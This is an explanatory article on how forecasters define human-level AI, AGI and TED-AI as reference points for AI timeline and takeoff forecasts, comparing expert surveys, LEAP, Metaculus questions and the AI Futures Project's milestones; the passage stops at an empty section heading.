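# Human-level AI as a reference point in AI timeline and takeoff forecasts

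## What a human-level reference point is and why forecasts use one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability distribution over years. A takeoff forecast estimates how long AI will then take to get from one advanced level to a much higher one. Both require a description of a future AI system, and forecasters mostly describe it by comparing it with people. The best-known terms are "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means roughly AI that can do almost everything people can do with their minds. Different authors mean different things by these terms, so readers learn little from a date for either one until the author explains what they mean.

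A prediction such as even odds of "AGI by 2032" is a forecast only if there is some way to tell whether AGI has arrived. Forecasting the speed of takeoff requires defining both a start and an end. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, measures takeoff from the point where AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company to the point of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. If takeoff were measured from a later point, such as AI that equals top human experts, the same future would count as a faster takeoff.

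The word "benchmark" can cause confusion because people in the field use it in two senses. It can mean a reference point, which is an imagined level of ability whose arrival someone forecasts, or a test, which is a scored set of tasks that researchers give to real AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, uses the word both ways. It describes Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game as implying a benchmark for human-level AI, and it also reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that AI systems come close to the top score. Saturating a test does not show that an AI system has reached the reference point. The AI Futures Project extrapolates test results to estimate when AI will reach its reference points, but concedes that tests are "only a proxy for real-world abilities".

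### Four choices in every definition

Anyone who defines human-level AI has to choose which humans to compare it with, such as a typical worker, someone at the 90th percentile of an occupation, or the best person alive. They also have to choose the tasks, which might be all cognitive work, most paid work, or a short list of jobs. They have to set limits on cost and speed, since a machine that does a job for a million dollars an hour differs from one that does it for a human wage. Finally, they have to decide whether the system only has to exist or must also be in use.

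Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, shows how a forecast's purpose should guide these choices. Someone interested in the job market might forecast when machines will be able to replace median-skilled workers in 70% of occupations, after 12 months of training and at the same cost as a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis, and ask when a machine will match the 90th-percentile worker in each after one month of training, at any cost. Few forecasters are this exact. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses the top of the human range, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task "as well as any human". Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has two definitions, according to The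 Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI can also produce exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

Legg's forecast date is three to six years later if AI must match the most exceptional people rather than most people. If the people and tasks stay the same but the AI must also work at human cost, the milestone isn't reached until its cost falls to that level.

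### Existing, in use, or changing the economy

Sarma and colleagues regard the last of these choices, existence or use, as a critical source of confusion and divide it into three stages. A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that built that system. Deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

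Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast when it will transform the economy. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right, if employment visibly changes fifteen years after one company has a working system. Longer delays have happened before. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

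AI may well move faster. Sarma and colleagues point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, that cloud computing can distribute software almost instantly, and that very capable AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because user numbers measure deployment and the economist's forecast is about jobs.

Agreeing on definitions resolves some disagreement about timelines, but much remains. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. But the definition can still affect people's decisions. In wargames that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

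### From the brain's computing power to named milestones

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered the practice of dating human-level AI from the computing power of the brain. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a million such detections at once, ten times a second, so matching it takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. This last step is the least rigorous, because it assumes that brain tissue does as much computing for its size as the retina does.

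Moravec then extrapolated the trend in computer hardware and predicted, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. This gives a date for human-level AI only if the software is also ready by then. Sarma and colleagues cite later analyses which suggest that algorithms, data and training methods matter independently of hardware.

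The AI Futures Project has collected the resulting dates. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers, and in 1999 he changed his date to 2040. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that it would come by 2029 and has kept to that year. Since 2001, Legg has given even odds of human-level AGI by 2028. The project thinks these predictions have held up surprisingly well compared with what the three men's contemporaries would probably have said. That seems fair for Kurzweil and Legg, though it relies on the project's own expectation of what the next few years will bring. Moravec's first date, 2010, passed without human-level AI.

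OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Of the four choices, this settles only the tasks, and those only partly: Sarma and colleagues note that it leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The charter does not specify which humans the systems must outperform, or at what price. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Judging whether that condition holds requires a timeline forecast, which depends on how one reads the definition of AGI.

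OpenAI has since put less weight on the term. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity without defining AGI. That September, OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its new model, Astra. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers who disagreed with that timing in opposite directions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came years ago with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet to learn. Part of the difficulty is that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, so a system such as a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow.

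Forecasters have practical reasons to care about the human level, because it is roughly where an employer could replace a person with a machine, and where AI could take over the work of improving AI. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", which is probably true on a scale of possible minds.

The AI Futures Project says it has basically abandoned "AGI" in favour of narrower milestones, each with its own definition, and uses the old term only to refer loosely to the whole group. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Another is top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as the best human specialists at nearly every kind of cognitive work.

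In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defends the vaguer terms by comparing AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud and take photographs from above it, even though nobody will be able to name the step at which they entered it. Ord grants that such concepts help most from a distance and much less near the boundary, and he thinks that with AGI it is "already getting a bit misty". This loss of usefulness near the boundary largely explains why forecasters in 2026 want finer milestones than Moravec needed.

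### How to read a forecast

Forecasters commonly summarise a distribution with three dates: the 10th percentile, the 50th percentile (the median) and the 90th percentile. These are the dates by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles holds 80% of the probability. The forecaster also gives a 10% chance that the event happens after the 90th percentile date or never happens.

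In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave such dates for the automated coder, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
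| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three men's medians span a little over two years. Their 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, but their 90th percentiles span forty years. Lifland's range is also very lopsided, with his 10th percentile less than three years before his median and his 90th forty years after it. Most AI timelines are lopsided in the same direction, because an event that hasn't happened yet can't happen before today but can always take longer.

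When a forecast distribution has a long tail of later years, the most likely year, or mode, comes before the median. Ord gives the example of Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI, which had a mode of 2028 even though Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance of TED-AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. The mean, or expected value, can differ from both. In a December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg reported a mode of about 2025 and a mean of 2028. The mean was later because of the probability he gave to the 2030s.

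Early in 2026 the Guardian and others reported that Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had pushed his date back. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objected that the articles had compared an old mode, or most likely date, with a new model's prediction when every parameter was set to its median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and had since moved to the end of 2030, a smaller shift than a comparison starting from 2027 suggested.

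A model's output also differs from a forecaster's overall view, which the AI Futures Project calls "all-things-considered". The model turns a set of assumptions into a distribution, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025 Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, and he pushed the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His date for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model did not include the automation of hardware research or of the wider economy. A date from this group may therefore be either the model's output or the forecaster's adjusted view.

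Forecasts of AI progress can be badly off. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution was a 1.7-times speed-up. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect that an AI able to make a company's human researchers unnecessary will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By their definition, such a system must also be able to do all the coding, so Lifland and Halstead's August medians no longer stand.

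## Human level in expert surveys and forecasting questions

Moravec, Legg and Kokotajlo each chose their own target to forecast. Surveys and forecasting sites give hundreds or thousands of people the same written definition. Changes in the wording and form of the question have moved the answers by decades, although in principle answers based on a shared definition should differ only because people disagree about AI.

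### Two definitions under one name

Early surveys defined human-level AI vaguely. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to get "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", without specifying which adults or which tasks. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided the phrase "human-level" because they found it elusive and likely to provoke resistance. They also avoided "artificial general intelligence", because it would have associated their questionnaire with one group of researchers. They used a new term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

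Even this definition caused problems. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should perhaps have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do. An AI that could do only the few dozen largest occupations might be able to do most workers' jobs but not most professions.

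"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" reports the results of a questionnaire sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013, which 170 of 549 people answered. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The sample leaned towards enthusiasts, since 72 of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on general AI in Oxford. That group's median date for a 50% chance was also 2040, while the median for the 29 respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors was 2050.

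In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) use the same name for a much harder target. They define HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". The earlier definition covered only "most professions", required machines to do them "at least as well" as humans, and set no condition on cost. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any part of a task where being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. Physical work counts, so the machines must outperform surgeons and electricians as well as programmers.

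The shared name has misled careful readers. Sarma and colleagues describe the newer HLMI correctly in their summary, but they quote Müller and Bostrom's definition when they discuss how wording affects its forecast date. The AI researchers had forecast when machines would do everything better and more cheaply than human workers. Anyone relying on that passage would think they had forecast when machines would do most jobs as well as an ordinary person, which should happen sooner, possibly much sooner.

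### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, in which 738 researchers had put it at 2060. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, that date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

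Some of the respondents answered a question about occupations instead. Grace and colleagues count an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". Respondents were again told to ignore the intrinsic advantages of being human and consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, but the instructions rule out that requirement. The combined forecast gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date in the 2022 survey was 2164.

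The 69-year gap between the forecasts for all tasks (2047) and all occupations (2116) is hard to explain. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do nearly every occupation, if not all. A forecaster with consistent beliefs would give similar dates for both. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one survey.

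Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". This should make the HLMI date earlier, because it excludes wars and similar disasters. But it would explain most of the gap only if respondents expected disruptions serious enough to delay AI by many decades.

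The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for that too. They therefore had a difficult case in mind when they reached the question about full automation, whereas nothing in the HLMI question prompted respondents to look for the hardest task.

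Respondents may also think that a job involves more than its tasks, such as deciding which task to do next and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. But deciding what to do next is itself a task, so the HLMI definition already covers it. The two sets of questions differed in all these ways at once, so the survey results can't be used to tell how much each difference contributed.

A third set of answers is closer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At the same rate, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because reaching human level in one area of AI is a smaller achievement than beating people at everything.

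### Asking for years or for probabilities

The form of the question had a separate effect. Half of the respondents had to name the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half had to give the probability that it would be feasible within a set number of years. A person with a single, settled forecast would give matching answers to both. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from 2023, and the medians do not match:

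| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Respondents who were asked to name a year gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Those who were asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40. When Grace and colleagues combined the individual answers within each half, the 50% point was again twice as far away for the second half, at 34 years compared with 17. The published date of 2047 combines both halves, and there is no obvious reason to trust one more than the other.

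The published date also depends on how the analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the probabilities for each year. The average probability reaches 50% in 2047. Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few enormous answers would dominate the mean. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years.

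The average forecast gives full automation a 50% chance of being feasible by 2116, but probably few respondents hold a view close to that average. Adamczewski found that one large group gave full automation almost no chance of being feasible by 2080 or 2100, while another large group thought it nearly certain by then.

Adamczewski also found that the HLMI date is reported far more widely than the date for full automation. Since the two questions seem to ask about nearly the same event, he recommends combining them. His combined estimate gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. His 50% date differs from the HLMI date of 2047 partly because it includes the question about occupations and partly because he takes the median of the respondents' curves where Grace and colleagues took the mean, a choice he has very little confidence in. Combining the questions stops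 people from quoting only the date they prefer, but if respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

The experts also disagree widely. In his figures, the middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

Both surveys also included a question about takeoff. Müller and Bostrom asked how long after HLMI it would take for machines to greatly surpass every human in most professions, and the median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions, and got 10% and 60% for the same periods. Their takeoff starts from more capable machines but has to end with AI far ahead in every profession, so it isn't clear whether it is longer or shorter than Müller and Bostrom's. The lower thirty-year figure therefore doesn't show that researchers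 had become more doubtful about a fast takeoff.

### The 2026 expert panel

A more recent survey defines its target in more detail. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

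- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition specifies which people, which tasks and what cost, and it requires the system to be on sale. It is strict in that the system must meet the standard in every occupation, but lenient in that it can fail at 10% of the tasks in each one. If those tasks include something essential, the system may qualify as AGI without being able to replace anyone. A footnote to the same results describes the target as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher standard and closer to TED-AI.

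The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The Institute's heading refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but the experts gave even odds by that year only on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, so around 2057. These are approximations, since multiplying two medians does not give exactly the median of each person's own product.

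That is about ten years later than the 2047 date in the survey by Grace and colleagues, even though LEAP's target is easier in several ways. It excludes physical work, and the AI may fail at some tasks and cost more than a person. The target is harder in that the system must be commercially available and beat strong professionals, but these two conditions probably wouldn't add a decade by themselves. The LEAP panel also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from who answered and how the surveyors asked, so comparing dates across surveys is a poor way to judge which definition is harder to meet.

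### Forecasting the panel's own opinion

LEAP's AGI question resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists, so panelists are forecasting their own group's future opinion. A vote is more practical than testing an AI system in every non-physical occupation. But the panel might agree too early after some impressive demonstrations, or too late because its members have come to expect more of anything called AGI. The written definition makes these errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

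An earlier LEAP question that also relied on the panel's opinion led to a dispute. In the first wave, in 2025, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at that point, choose each as the best match for reality. It reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress.

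*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, but not a 55% chance. Likewise, a panelist who expects 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" should answer 23%, however likely they think rapid progress is.

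One of the LEAP report's authors defended the original presentation, arguing that the question used an established method in which forecasters predict a group's later judgement, which makes it possible to reward them for accuracy. But the method doesn't turn a vote share into a probability, and by December 2025 the Institute had changed its text. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question avoids this flaw by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

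The critic also complained in the post that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The critic worried that calling this "slow" would push people's answers upward. The LEAP author replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. To find out whether the choice of scenarios affected the answers, the Institute would have to give a comparable group a different set and compare the results.

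The critic's claim that the slow scenario is "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" is less well supported. In that scenario, AI rarely solves difficult new problems, and people still have to heavily rewrite its full-length novels. This falls far short of LEAP's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, including research and writing.

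### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website that combines the predictions of anyone who wants to take part. Its two best-known questions about AGI replace a broad definition with a short list of tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award;
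- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

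A public demonstration would settle the question, and so would a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

At the end of October 2025, the median forecast was October 17, 2027. In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick said that only the Atari game was left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT, while the question requires one system that can do everything. The question also limits how many SAT exams the system can be trained on, which is hard to meet for models trained on much of the internet. By then, the remaining obstacles had more to do with the details of the criteria than with how general AI systems had become.

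Matthew Barnett wrote the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, in 2020. Its tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows text, images and audio, and in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose a machine. It must also answer questions well across many fields of expertise, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and have the robotic skill to assemble a detailed model Ferrari.

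In February 2025, the median forecast for AGI on Barnett's Metaculus question was April 2030, with the middle half of the distribution running from late 2026 to 2038. The median had slipped to October 2033 by October 2025, but by early December 2026 it was back to April 15, 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. An advantage of keeping the question's criteria fixed is that these swings reflect changes in what forecasters believed or in who was forecasting, not a changing definition of AGI.

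The disadvantage is that the criteria leave out a lot. Neither question limits cost or requires the AI to do an actual job, and a system could pass every test without being able to run a month-long project or produce original research. Sarma and colleagues argue that such criteria are easier to meet than most definitions of AGI and so produce earlier dates. This is clearly true of the weakly general question, but less clear for the harder one because it includes a robotics requirement. An AI that could do all the world's office work and science but could not assemble a model car would meet LEAP's definition of AGI but not Barnett's.

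Metaculus forecasters expect general AI in 2030, while LEAP's superforecasters give a conditional median of 2047. Different criteria explain only part of this gap. The LEAP answers date from the spring of 2026, before much of that year's progress. Superforecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, as Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* when he compared earlier predictions with the previous 18 months of progress.

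Metaculus also has a takeoff question on how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. At the end of October 2025, the median of 332 forecasters was 32.8 months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from about 9 to 135 months. Adding 32.8 months to the median date for weakly general AI, October 2027, gives superintelligence in July 2030. But the site's median for general AI at that time was June 2033, so the combined forecasts put superintelligence about three years before general AI. Medians from separate questions don't add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the takeoff question. Some of them may also have imagined a starting point much more capable than a program that can pass the SAT and navigate an Atari game.

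## AI that dominates top human experts

LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, and the harder Metaculus question requires it to pass tests that at least some humans can pass. AI could therefore meet both requirements while the top specialists in many fields are still better than any AI. This matters for takeoff forecasts because a company whose best researchers still outperform its AI has a reason to keep them, and its progress depends partly on how fast they work.

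In December 2024, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a level of AI capability defined relative to top human experts. His post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, ranks AI systems mainly by how much they speed up an AI company's staff. A "3x AI", for instance, is as useful to the company as having its employees work three times faster. This measure becomes less helpful once the company could do without its staff, so Greenblatt added a separate level for when human cognitive labour is "totally obsolete". He called it top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TEDAI, which most people now write as TED-AI. Some people already used "AGI" for the same thing, but he thought a new, precisely defined term would be clearer.

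### Greenblatt's conditions

Under Greenblatt's definition, a TED-AI must "strictly dominate top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks", meaning tasks that people can do through remote work. It must also be at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. The experts can use only AI systems that were publicly available by January 2023.

One option strictly dominates another if it is better in every case, not just on average. Without this condition, an AI that was very bad at negotiating contracts could still qualify if its skill at programming and mathematics raised its average score above the experts'. The word "virtually" allows an unspecified number of exceptions.

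Using top experts as the standard means an AI doesn't qualify while a field's leading people can still do things it can't. It also makes the standard very broad, because the AI has to beat tax lawyers at tax law and chip designers at chip design, and no human comes close to doing both. Even a TED-AI only slightly better than each specialist would know and do far more than any one person.

"Cognitive" needs a boundary because almost all work requires thought. When someone on the blog Astral Codex Ten defined AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a reader asked whether plumbing counts, since a plumber needs a lot of knowledge as well as the ability to climb under a house. Remote work is easier to recognise. *Consequences of automating remote work*, from the research group Epoch AI, defines it as work that someone can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet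 connection. This excludes plumbers, along with the surgeons and electricians whom machines must outperform to count as HLMI, so a TED-AI could exist in a world with no good robots.

The speed condition applies to how long the AI takes to finish a task, not how quickly it produces text. It excludes a system that gets expert results only after weeks of attempts.

The cost condition deals with a similar problem. Some AI systems do better the more computing power they use, and one of Greenblatt's readers asked what it means to succeed at a task if success takes an "obscene amount" of it. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs eight hours, for a total of $800. A TED-AI would have to do the task better than the expert within four hours. Greenblatt's wording allows the factor of five to apply to either the total cost or the hourly rate, so the most the AI could cost is $4,000 on the first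 reading and $2,000 (four hours at $500 an hour) on the second.

The January 2023 condition is the least obvious. Greenblatt wanted to avoid a comparison in which the human expert mostly defers to an AI. An expert who can copy the AI's answer will rarely do worse than the AI, so no AI could strictly dominate experts who had access to it. He also wanted to avoid a comparison with future people whose abilities AI has greatly increased. A fixed date gives forecasters a human standard that doesn't rise with each new model. But the comparison becomes harder to make over time, since fewer and fewer experts work without newer AI.

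Greenblatt guessed that a TED-AI would seem roughly as smart as a top expert and would outperform the expert through its other advantages. He thought it could do tasks that take a person more than a year, and that human help would no longer be relevant. One commenter expected a TED-AI to seem much smarter than the top experts in more than half of fields, because its weakest fields would be the last to reach the standard.

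### The AI Futures Project's version

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the companion to *AI 2027*, listed four milestones, of which three concerned coding and AI research and the last was superintelligence. None marked the point at which AI had caught up with experts in general. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had filled that gap with TED-AI, which it now uses as its meaning of "AGI" when charting its members' past forecasts. The two definitions share some history, since Lifland was among those who gave Greenblatt feedback on his post.

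For its forecasting model, the group turned the idea into a thought experiment. The AI arrives in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It qualifies if it could then "fully automate 95% of remote work jobs in the US". It doesn't have to do all of them at once, because there may not be enough chips to run that many copies, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with only half of the country's AI computing power.

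| | Greenblatt's definition (2024) | The AI Futures Project's test (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do | Cognitive tasks | Whole remote jobs in the US |
| How much of it | "Virtually all" | 95% |
| Human standard | Top experts with the AI of January 2023 | Not stated |
| Speed | At least twice as fast | Not stated |
| Cost | At most five times the human cost | Any 10% of the jobs on half of US AI computing power |
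| Preparation | Not stated | Three months, with a large company's resources |

Placing the AI in the present day fixes the list of jobs. Otherwise, the list would change as employers stopped hiring people for work AI could already do, leaving people with the jobs that are hard for AI. An AI might then never be able to do 95% of the jobs that people still had.

The word "any" in the computing condition matters because a system might need little computing power to work as a customer service agent and an enormous amount to work as a research mathematician. The system has to meet the condition for the most demanding tenth of jobs as well as for the easiest. The condition is still fairly loose. If half of the country's AI computing power is only just enough for the hardest tenth of the jobs, all of it is enough for a fifth, or somewhat more if the other jobs need less. An AI that barely qualified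 might therefore be able to replace only about a fifth of American remote workers at one time, and people would keep the other jobs until someone built more chips.

Switching from tasks to jobs makes the target harder to reach in one way, because fully automating a job means doing every task in it. Suppose that each job consists of 20 tasks and that the tasks an AI can't do are scattered at random across jobs. An AI that can do 99% of tasks could then fully do only 82% of jobs (0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times). To do 95% of jobs, it would need to do about 99.7% of tasks. If its weaknesses were concentrated in a few occupations, 95% of tasks would be enough. Real weaknesses probably fall between these two extremes. Poor vision, for example, would affect many jobs but not all of them.

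The human standard changes in the opposite direction. To automate a job, an AI only has to do it as well as the people who hold it. It would have to match top experts to automate their jobs, but they hold only a small share of the jobs in any field. If that share is under 5%, an AI could pass the test without matching any of them. The group's test for superintelligence specifies how far the AI must surpass the best human in each job, but its test for TED-AI has no such requirement. Taken literally, the TED-AI test describes AI that can replace almost all remote workers, which is a lower standard than dominating top experts.

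I expect the group would reply that an AI able to do such varied work after three months' preparation would be better than top experts at most of it anyway.

 That may well be true, but it is a prediction about what such an AI would be like and not part of the test.

### One name, several short descriptions

The group put the full test in a footnote, so few readers see it. Most see only short descriptions, which vary. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and again in August, the AI Futures Project required a TED-AI only to be "at least as good as" the top experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". In November, Lifland and colleagues described TED-AIs in one place as "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" and in another as AIs that "can automate all white-collar work".

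The difference between "at least as good as" and "better than" matters little, because an AI is unlikely to stay exactly level with the experts for long. Leaving out "cognitive" would, if taken literally, require the AI to beat surgeons at surgery. The phrase about white-collar work is the most likely to mislead, because it has no "virtually" and covers people who must work in person, such as head teachers and trial lawyers. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI meeting this description would arrive before 2028, and a reader who took "all" literally would think this forecast bolder than one for 95% of remote jobs.

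### An engineer who knows one plant

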